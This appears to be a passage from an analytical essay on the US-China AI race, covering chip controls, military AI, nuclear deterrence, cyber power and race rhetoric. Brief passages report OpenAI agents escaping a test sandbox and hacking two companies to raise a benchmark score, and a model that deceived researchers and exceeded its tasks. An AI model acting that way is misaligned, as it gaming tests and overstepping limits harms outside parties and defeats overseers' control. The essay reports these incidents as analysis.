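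The argument against the controls is that they give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argued in 2025 that the restrictions had coincided with faster Chinese chip production and more efficient models. More recently, Z.AI has said that its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models with two to three trillion.

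In 2025, SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek still ran most of its traffic on Western chips. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that, over a two-hour period, the typical user waited 277 milliseconds for a reply to begin.

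The test was easier than it looks. An average request contained about 98,000 tokens, but the chips had to process only about 2,800 of them because DeepSeek had already processed the other 97.2% and saved the results, according to Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026). Running a finished model is also easier than training one, which requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks. SemiAnalysis reported that Huawei's chips had delayed the training of an earlier DeepSeek model.

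Even so, every customer DeepSeek serves with Huawei's chips frees more of its Nvidia chips for training, as Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, told the newspaper. DeepSeek also published the code, so other Chinese companies can use it.

Supporters and critics of the controls could both be right, over different periods. Suppose China would have 40% of America's computing power without controls. With them it starts at 10%, but its share doubles every two years because its own industry grows faster. The controls would then leave China with less computing power for the first four years and more after that. That trade-off suits someone who expects AGI within four years. So far the evidence favours the controls, because the critics are right only if China's share grows quickly, and Epoch AI doubts that Huawei will catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

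The most useful thing to watch is whether a Chinese company can train a model close to the frontier on Chinese chips alone. Meituan, a delivery company, says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim in detail. If several companies did this and stayed within about seven months of the Americans, the case for the controls would be much weaker.

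The November rule should also affect the gap between models, but with a delay, because much of the training for models released in early 2027 will have used chips rented before the rule. If the gap grows towards 17 months by the end of 2027, computing power was the main constraint and the controls are working. If it stays at around seven months even though smuggling and renting have become much harder, Chinese developers need fewer chips than US officials think. Huawei's memory supply will be an earlier sign. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, and a faster fall would support the critics.

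China's response when it is allowed to buy American chips reveals just as much about the effect of the controls. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 after Washington had let sales resume. If Beijing keeps turning away good American chips, it wants self-reliance whatever Washington does, and lifting the controls would not slow that effort. If Chinese companies buy as many as they can and order fewer from Huawei, the critics are right that the controls have been protecting Huawei from its strongest competitor.

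## Whether leading in AI brings military superiority

American models have been about seven months ahead of Chinese ones on average, but armed forces still have to turn models into working systems, train people to use them, and have enough weapons to act on what the systems find. The wars in Ukraine and Iran are the best evidence so far of how much AI helps armed forces. Superintelligence might bring a far larger advantage, and Aschenbrenner thought it could let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces.

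### What armed forces do with AI

In January 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026), set out to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the strategy, which lists seven leading projects. Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology developers to try out new ways of fighting. Agent Network develops AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Hegseth wants a third project, Open Arsenal, to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", which is plausible for software but not for missiles. He also wants troops to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of release. He considers moving too slowly riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend.

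The Pentagon's main AI system for choosing targets is Maven, which began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video. Today's version, from the company Palantir, combines data from many sources. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and killed Iran's supreme leader, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). American forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days with Maven's help, or about 340 a day. Nobody has published an estimate of how many they would have hit without Maven.

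Nine months later the war was still undecided. The supreme leader's son had replaced him, Iran was still attacking American forces, and few oil tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. Hitting targets faster wins a war only if the enemy gives up after losing them, and Iran had not. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

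Faster targeting can also leave less time to catch mistakes. On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing at least 123 children. Bloomberg reported, as summarized in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), that an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Outsiders cannot check the review, so AI's share of the blame is uncertain. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the first American uses of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that AI targeting had reduced harm to civilians.

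In Ukraine, AI has helped most against radio jamming, which both armies use to cut the links between small attack drones and their pilots. A drone with a cheap onboard computer can lock on to a vehicle and fly the last few hundred metres by itself. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the drones' success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army that had needed about seven drones to hit one vehicle would then need one or two. Ukraine also uses AI to search drone video for targets. But Russia developed similar drones, and neither army broke through. Russia captured less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2025.

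Chinese strategists expect AI to change war fundamentally. They describe three stages of military modernisation: mechanised forces with tanks and aircraft, "informatised" forces linked by computer networks, and "intelligentised" forces, in which AI supports or makes many decisions and controls swarms of uncrewed weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". In such a war, commanders would use AI to find the few systems that an enemy's forces rely on to work together, such as satellites and command posts, and disable them before the enemy could respond.

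The idea that leading in AI brings military superiority is largely untested, since China has not fought a major war since 1979. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a Chinese arms maker had shown a military vehicle powered by DeepSeek's AI. It also reported a claim by Chinese researchers that a DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which would help a commander only if the scenarios resembled a real war.

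### Organisation as well as invention

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz had given reasons to expect such mixed results. He treated AI as a general-purpose technology, as Ding did later. Armed forces gain an advantage from such a technology by reorganising around it, and the inventor may not do this best. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw its planes mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as floating airfields, which transformed war at sea.

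In Horowitz's theory, how quickly an innovation spreads depends on its cost and how much it disrupts the organisation that adopts it. Cheap technology with commercial uses spreads quickly, so the first country to use it soon loses its advantage. Expensive and purely military technology, such as stealth aircraft, spreads slowly. Even a rich military can fail to adopt a disruptive innovation, because the officers who would have to approve it built their careers on the old way of fighting.

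He expected Maven to be fairly easy to adopt because software that analyses drone video threatens nobody's status. Swarms of cheap drones would be harder because they compete with fighter pilots and expensive aircraft. He has largely been right. Maven's users doubled within months, while the Pentagon's drone programmes remained so scattered that Hegseth proposed a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should begin operating by October 2027. Ukraine, with a far smaller budget, created a separate drone branch in 2024. It also awards units points for confirmed hits, and units can exchange the points for more drones.

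A military that adopts new models slowly can lose the benefit of its country's lead in AI. Suppose American models are seven months ahead, but the Pentagon takes nine months to install a new one while the Chinese military takes two. Troops on both sides would then be using equally good models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an American official who said that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems.

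The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is further evidence that having slightly better models matters less than it seems. By September 2026, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic's models to those of other companies. Emil Michael, the official in charge, said some Maven users preferred the replacements. He had an incentive to praise his own decision, but the military did manage to change models during a war.

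Supplies also limit what AI can do. At the conference Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that building supply chains able to support such intense fighting for months or years was a challenge. The military also lacks the secure computing power it needs to train models on secret data, which it can't do in ordinary commercial data centres.

Horowitz did allow for a larger advantage if the necessary computing power became too expensive for most countries. This has partly happened with frontier models, though anyone can download an open-weight model that someone else has paid to train. He was also writing about AI that performs specific tasks. A much more capable system might design better drones and reorganise their production, but people would still have to build the factories and train the troops. James Fearon argues in the essay collection by Kreps and colleagues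 that AI's most important military effect may therefore be on a country's arms industry.

### Whether AI could overturn nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to destroy an attacker's cities even after suffering a nuclear attack. Fearon points out that this capability protects even weak countries. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. He compares older conflicts to wrestling matches, which favour the stronger side, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which countries bid by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more can win. Even if AI made America's economy and army far stronger, invading China would still be extremely dangerous unless AI could also prevent Chinese retaliation.

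*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how AI might help an attacker try to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could launch any. Drones could constantly watch mobile missile launchers while software combined their video with other intelligence in nearly real time. Underwater sensors could listen for submarines in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

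Fearon replies that thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could realistically test. If an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each of a country's 100 launchers, it has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 99%, it would need a 99.99% chance against each launcher. The defender can make this harder by using decoys and keeping bombers in the air. If the oceans became too transparent to hide missile submarines, China could even keep them in Lake Qinghai, far from any enemy ship.

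Missile defence has to be almost perfect too. If a country fires 300 warheads and the defence stops 95% of them, 15 still get through. The attacker can add decoys and use missiles that change course at random, which no AI can predict. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop bombs smuggled in with other contraband. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in trucks and used them to attack bombers at their bases.

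A first strike and a missile defence would be more dangerous together. Suppose the attacker destroys each of the 100 launchers with 99% probability and can stop 95% of the missiles fired by any survivors. If each launcher carries one warhead, there is a 95% chance that no warhead gets through. A reckless leader might find those odds tempting. Fearon's strongest argument is that nobody could know these percentages before trying, and the attacker could lose a city through one mistake.

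AI could also attack the systems that carry launch orders. Countries can protect these systems by cutting them off from outside networks, changing codes often and keeping copies on paper. They can also program missiles in advance so that they need no further instructions, which Fearon admits is dangerous. Hacking would usually give an attacker only some time to destroy the weapons before the defender repaired the damage. Fearon has no good answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers, though he notes that nuclear weapons might not be the worst problem then.

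His case is less certain if an intelligence explosion improves AI within months, because a defender would need years to build a new submarine. But an attacker would also need time to build sensors and interceptors, and its rivals would probably notice. Hacking command systems requires much less new hardware, so a sudden lead in AI would be most dangerous there. All of this assumes people keep control of the AI.

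AI could still help a country defeat opponents that lack nuclear weapons, or take territory that a nuclear power would not risk its cities to defend. Fearon mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan, in which better targeting might disable nearby American forces early. He guesses that AI will favour defenders overall because attackers have to move across open ground, and the fighting in Ukraine supports this guess.

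### Cyber power

Hacking fits Horowitz's argument less well, because a small team can use a capable model without reorganising an army. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that one researcher and its Mythos Preview model had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that experts had examined for two years. The work took 60 hours of the model's time and cost about $100,000. HAWK was not yet in use, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

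On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. They did not name the algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

A country that secretly discovered a weakness in its rival's codes might be able to read the rival's messages or forge its orders. The Allies gained a great deal from reading German codes in the Second World War, partly because Germany kept trusting them. The advantage ends when the rival learns of the weakness and changes its codes. The country may also find it hard to keep the advantage to itself, since two American companies made their discoveries separately and Chinese developers may be only about four months behind in hacking.

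Four months could be enough to do lasting damage, because hackers can leave hidden ways back into a system. But the leading country also has to protect its own networks, which often rely on the same cryptography. According to The Record (December 2026), three days before the companies' announcement the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to switch to newer standards faster. A lead may therefore be most useful for finding and fixing a country's own weaknesses first.

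Fearon thinks that hacking might discourage war slightly if both sides were equally good at it, since neither could be sure its own weapons would work. But a country that could secure its own systems while disabling its enemy's would have a real advantage in a conventional attack, at least for a short time.

### How a race might cause war

An AI race could start a war even if AI never gave any country military superiority. Rendall and colleagues worry that a country might attack because it fears a shift in the balance of power.

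Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 15 by going to war. One has a 50% chance of winning today, so fighting is worth 50 − 15 = 35 to it. If its rival's AI will soon cut that chance to 5%, the rival could then expect 95 − 15 = 80 from fighting, so it would offer at most 20 in a deal. The first country does better by attacking now. Its rival could promise a better deal later, but nobody could enforce that promise.

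Nuclear weapons increase what each side would lose in a war. If that loss is 60, attacking now is worth −10, and almost any deal is better. This is a good reason to think deliberate war is unlikely. But a frightened government might try something smaller, such as the sabotage that supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction predict, and its rival might mistake that for the start of a war.

Two rival governments could misjudge which of them is stronger, especially if one does not know that its weapons have already been hacked. Both could then expect to win. In a crisis, each would have to sort through huge amounts of AI-generated information with little time to think.

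Faster conventional war may also put pressure on nuclear decisions. A government that fears losing its leaders or its weapons within minutes might let local commanders launch without further orders, or launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. In 1983, a Soviet warning system gave a false alarm of incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. AI might make fewer errors, but developers would have to train it largely on simulated attacks, and an officer who had learned to trust it might not question its warnings.

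The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a system that could pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and headquarters did not respond. A weaker nuclear power might want an AI version. Horowitz doubts that most militaries would take such risks, because they want their systems to work and their leaders want to control any escalation. The 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi on nuclear decisions supports his view, though the understanding Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit is less definite.

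In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that countries confident in their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack have less reason to use AI dangerously. An American attempt to escape Chinese retaliation could therefore make Americans less safe, even if it gave them no real advantage, because China might respond by automating its launch decisions or hiding nuclear bombs abroad.

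### Whether faster development would bring stability

Sarah Kreps thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because governments know something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty helped produce crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten this period. Once developed, AGI could help governments predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions, and rivals might avoid some misunderstandings if they used similar simulations.

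Her argument depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments can see roughly how capable each other's models are from published tests and the computing power used in training. She also grants that a country that hides its progress may gain an advantage. This is a serious problem because the leading American laboratories have unreleased models. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts have also urged the Pentagon's renamed AI office to share more with the public, as it used to.

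Knowing more about the balance of power does not always make it more stable. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams took the greatest risks when they knew exactly how far apart they were. Clearer information may also have increased the danger during the Cold War. By late 1961, American satellites had revealed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than Americans had feared, and the US government said so publicly. Many historians think this was one reason Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year. Openness would calm a rival that learned it was roughly level or could still retaliate, but might frighten one that learned it was about to fall hopelessly behind.

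## Whether competition weakens safety, and whether talk of a race creates one

Kreps's hope that faster development would bring stability depends on developers staying careful while they hurry, and many of them doubt that they can. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked Washington to support an international effort to build the means of slowing AI down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", a phrase reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In formal models of racing, competition also weakens safety, but these models assume from the start that precautions slow development.

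Two kinds of competition could weaken safety. Competing for customers and investors may tempt companies to cut tests short, while states competing for power may drop the laws that would require those tests.

### Giving up rules in order to win

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri describes a belief he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, that every month gained in developing AI helps national security more than removing any danger through regulation would. A government that believes this will try to win first and write the rules later. If its rival believes the same, both drop their safeguards, and each is exposed to accidents and misuse of the other's AI as well as its own.

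Giving up safety rules to get ahead makes sense only if a lead lasts, if the rules slow developers down noticeably, and if being first adds more to a country's safety than hasty development takes away. As evidence against a lasting lead, Abiri cites Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The best American model's advantage there over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Such votes are a rough measure. On Epoch AI's broader measure, Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind, which is still a short lead to give up safety rules for.

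Whether rules slow developers down depends on the rule. Suppose a law made every American company wait a month before releasing a model but let it keep working on the next one. The American lead would shrink from seven months to six and stay there, because the delays would not accumulate. A law that slowed research itself by 10% would shrink the lead by 1.2 months every year, eliminating it in about six years.

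Abiri's third point is that racing gives hackers and makers of biological weapons better tools, because dangerous AI capabilities soon spread beyond the country that developed them. This is plausible, but it also weakens the case for one country regulating alone. If such capabilities spread within months, American rules protect Americans for only those months unless other countries adopt similar rules.

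### What governments have done

American companies and politicians have used fear of China to argue against regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and its supporters warned that America would lose to China without it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Trump made a similar attempt in December 2025 with an order against state AI laws.

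States have passed laws on AI. California's first major bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to test powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, but his stated objection was that it regulated models by their size rather than by how people used them.

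Since January 2026, a milder California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

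The race argument has not stopped state regulation, though it may have helped to weaken it. It has also become harder to argue that audits would make America lose the race, since Trump signed a White House accord in September 2026 in which six companies voluntarily agreed to hire outside auditors. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord leaves room to turn these steps into law later.

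China regulates AI too. Its binding 2023 rules for generative AI services require companies to file details of their algorithms, undergo security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". Regulators dropped two demands from the draft, a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic rule that everything a model wrote should be accurate. Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, thinks Beijing is deliberately lenient to give Chinese companies an advantage. But Beijing kept the controls it cared about most, which concern political content far more than the danger of losing control of AI.

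The Trump administration has been selective as well. Garekar reports that it acted against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026 because it feared users could get around their safeguards against hacking. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to parts of it, according to Nolan. Rivalry between states seems to affect which dangers governments act on more than whether they act. Governments are much quicker to restrict abilities that an enemy could use than to deal with a system that might escape its developers.

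### Rival companies and rival states

OpenAI's record in 2026 contains evidence for both sides. In July it disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause training. Some outside experts thought the incident might have crossed the threshold at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Nolan wrote.

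By September the company was releasing models quickly again, launching GPT-6 Astra early in the month and two related models, Sol and Luna, soon after. It then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). In tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

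This is good evidence that competition does not always override safety. OpenAI gave up a model it expected to be much better at working without human help. But it lost fairly little, since GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. An agent that deceives its users is also a bad product. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has pointed out that companies face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a damaging cyberattack. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to prevent failures that customers would notice or sue over. Those reasons are weaker for a danger that might appear only in a much more capable model. It would be much stronger evidence of restraint if a company held back its best model for six months while a competitor sold an equally good one.

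American developers face pressure mainly from each other. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compete with models of similar ability, while Chinese developers are behind. If OpenAI delays a model by two months, it may lose customers to Anthropic, but it will still be ahead of Chinese developers.

Rivalry between states weakens safety by blocking laws that would make every American company wait equally, which would remove much of the commercial reason to hurry. Without Chinese competition, American companies would still have reason to rush, but politicians would lose one of their best arguments for letting them. When the heads of several laboratories asked for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, Trump answered, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Within days of Xi's visit that month, he also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China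 on AI safety* (2026), although the two governments had just agreed to further talks.

Fear of China is one of several obstacles to regulating AI. Congress is divided on the issue along party lines, and Trump says the dangers are a hoax.

### Who promotes the race

Companies that want contracts or lighter regulation benefit when politicians believe in a race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that talk of a race with China for a decisive strategic advantage misrepresents what is happening and could create one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him as granting, however, that AI might one day let a leader keep its position indefinitely.

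He then studied who had spread the idea, with Coleman Snell and two journalists, Yi-Ling Liu and Shakeel Hashim, in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026). Liu's companion article for Transformer sets public statements beside the interests of the people who made them:

- In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
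- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, whom senators had summoned over the misuse of Facebook users' data, warned that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind China.
- In January 2025 Alexandr Wang of Scale AI bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". His company had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.
- In its advice on the action plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

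Companies use the same race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has likened selling them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to The Irish Times (2026). Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America will win by selling them to the world. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race story a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them government patronage.

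All this shows that the story is useful to the companies, but it could still be true, and Liu accepts that some of its promoters sincerely believe it. She also discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, had paid for research centres that seem to have influenced Biden's chip policy.

It is harder to show that the companies' talk changed what governments did. Liu traces American fears to China's own 2017 plan. She also reports that the idea of a sudden, decisive AGI spread among Biden's officials after ChatGPT's release, which came a month after the first big chip controls. Talk of a race to AGI may well have influenced the later controls, but it explains the original ones less well, since officials justified those mainly on military grounds.

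### How talk could make a race real

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a false belief that leads people to make it true. If enough depositors wrongly think a bank is failing, they withdraw their money and it fails. Talk of an AI race could work in a similar way:

1. An American executive tells Congress that China is racing to build AGI.
2. Washington restricts chip sales to China and announces that it intends to dominate AI.
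3. Chinese officials cite this as proof that America wants to hold China back, and spend more on chips and models.
4. American officials cite the spending as proof that the executive was right.

Parts of this have happened, as China's 2017 plan and America's 2022 chip controls showed. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony". Abiri adds that Xi urged the Politburo in April 2025 to master high-end chips, the kind of remark Americans then quote as proof of a race.

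Talk of a race can also weaken people who argue for caution. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its action plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. In 2026 American conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for "schmoozing" with Chinese officials after he discussed AI regulation with two Chinese scientists. These are anecdotes, but they suggest how such talk could make a race worse without anyone deciding to speed up.

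American warnings of an AI race with China may be self-fulfilling, but much more so for chips than for AGI. After almost a decade of these warnings, Chinese planners still write mostly about adoption and have not organised an effort to build superintelligence quickly.

### A rivalry under any name

The United States and China also compete over Taiwan, trade and military power in the Pacific, and they would probably compete over AI whatever anyone called it. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, adds that states find it hard to tell military uses of AI from civilian ones. That difficulty can set off a security dilemma even if the rivals avoid hostile language. American controls can also leave Chinese companies short of chips whether or not Washington calls its policy a race. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect"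 in which American controls provoke China to look for leverage of its own.

This explains well why the countries are rivals, but not why they would treat AI as a sprint with a finish line. Uncertainty about military uses is also not enough to cause fear. Both soldiers and civilians can use British AI, yet Washington does not fear it. Hostility must have some other source, and stories about a rival's intentions can make it worse.

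American chip policy suggests that the word "race" matters less than what officials expect the race to lead to. Biden's officials, several of whom worried about AGI, tried to keep chips from China. Trump's officials still spoke of a race, but some of them doubted that AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that it was "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Winning the race came to mean getting the world to use American technology. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the result as the breakdown of a consensus that security came before sales.

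### Telling the two accounts apart

One way to test these explanations is to check the order of events. If talk drives the rivalry, Chinese leaders should turn towards AGI after aggressive American speeches, even when Washington has done nothing new. If the rivalry has deeper causes, they should react to chip rules, weapons and new models, whatever the tone of the speeches.

In the autumn of 2026, the White House talked of winning the race while agreeing to more safety talks, and it tightened the chip rules just before a cordial meeting between Trump and Xi. If Beijing responds with more money for chips and no new interest in AGI, Ó hÉigeartaigh's critics will have the better explanation. A large Chinese AGI programme would be harder to interpret, because it could be a response to American talk of a race or to Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest models. Records of what Chinese leaders told each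 other would help settle the question, but outsiders rarely see them.

The two explanations also suggest different remedies. If Kot is right, inspections that let each country distinguish civilian from military computing would ease the rivalry even if politicians kept talking about a race. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, more accurate information about China's plans and less alarming language would help even without inspections. The talks between Washington and Beijing test Ó hÉigeartaigh's remedy on a small scale, since officials can hear about each other's plans directly but do not get access to data centres.
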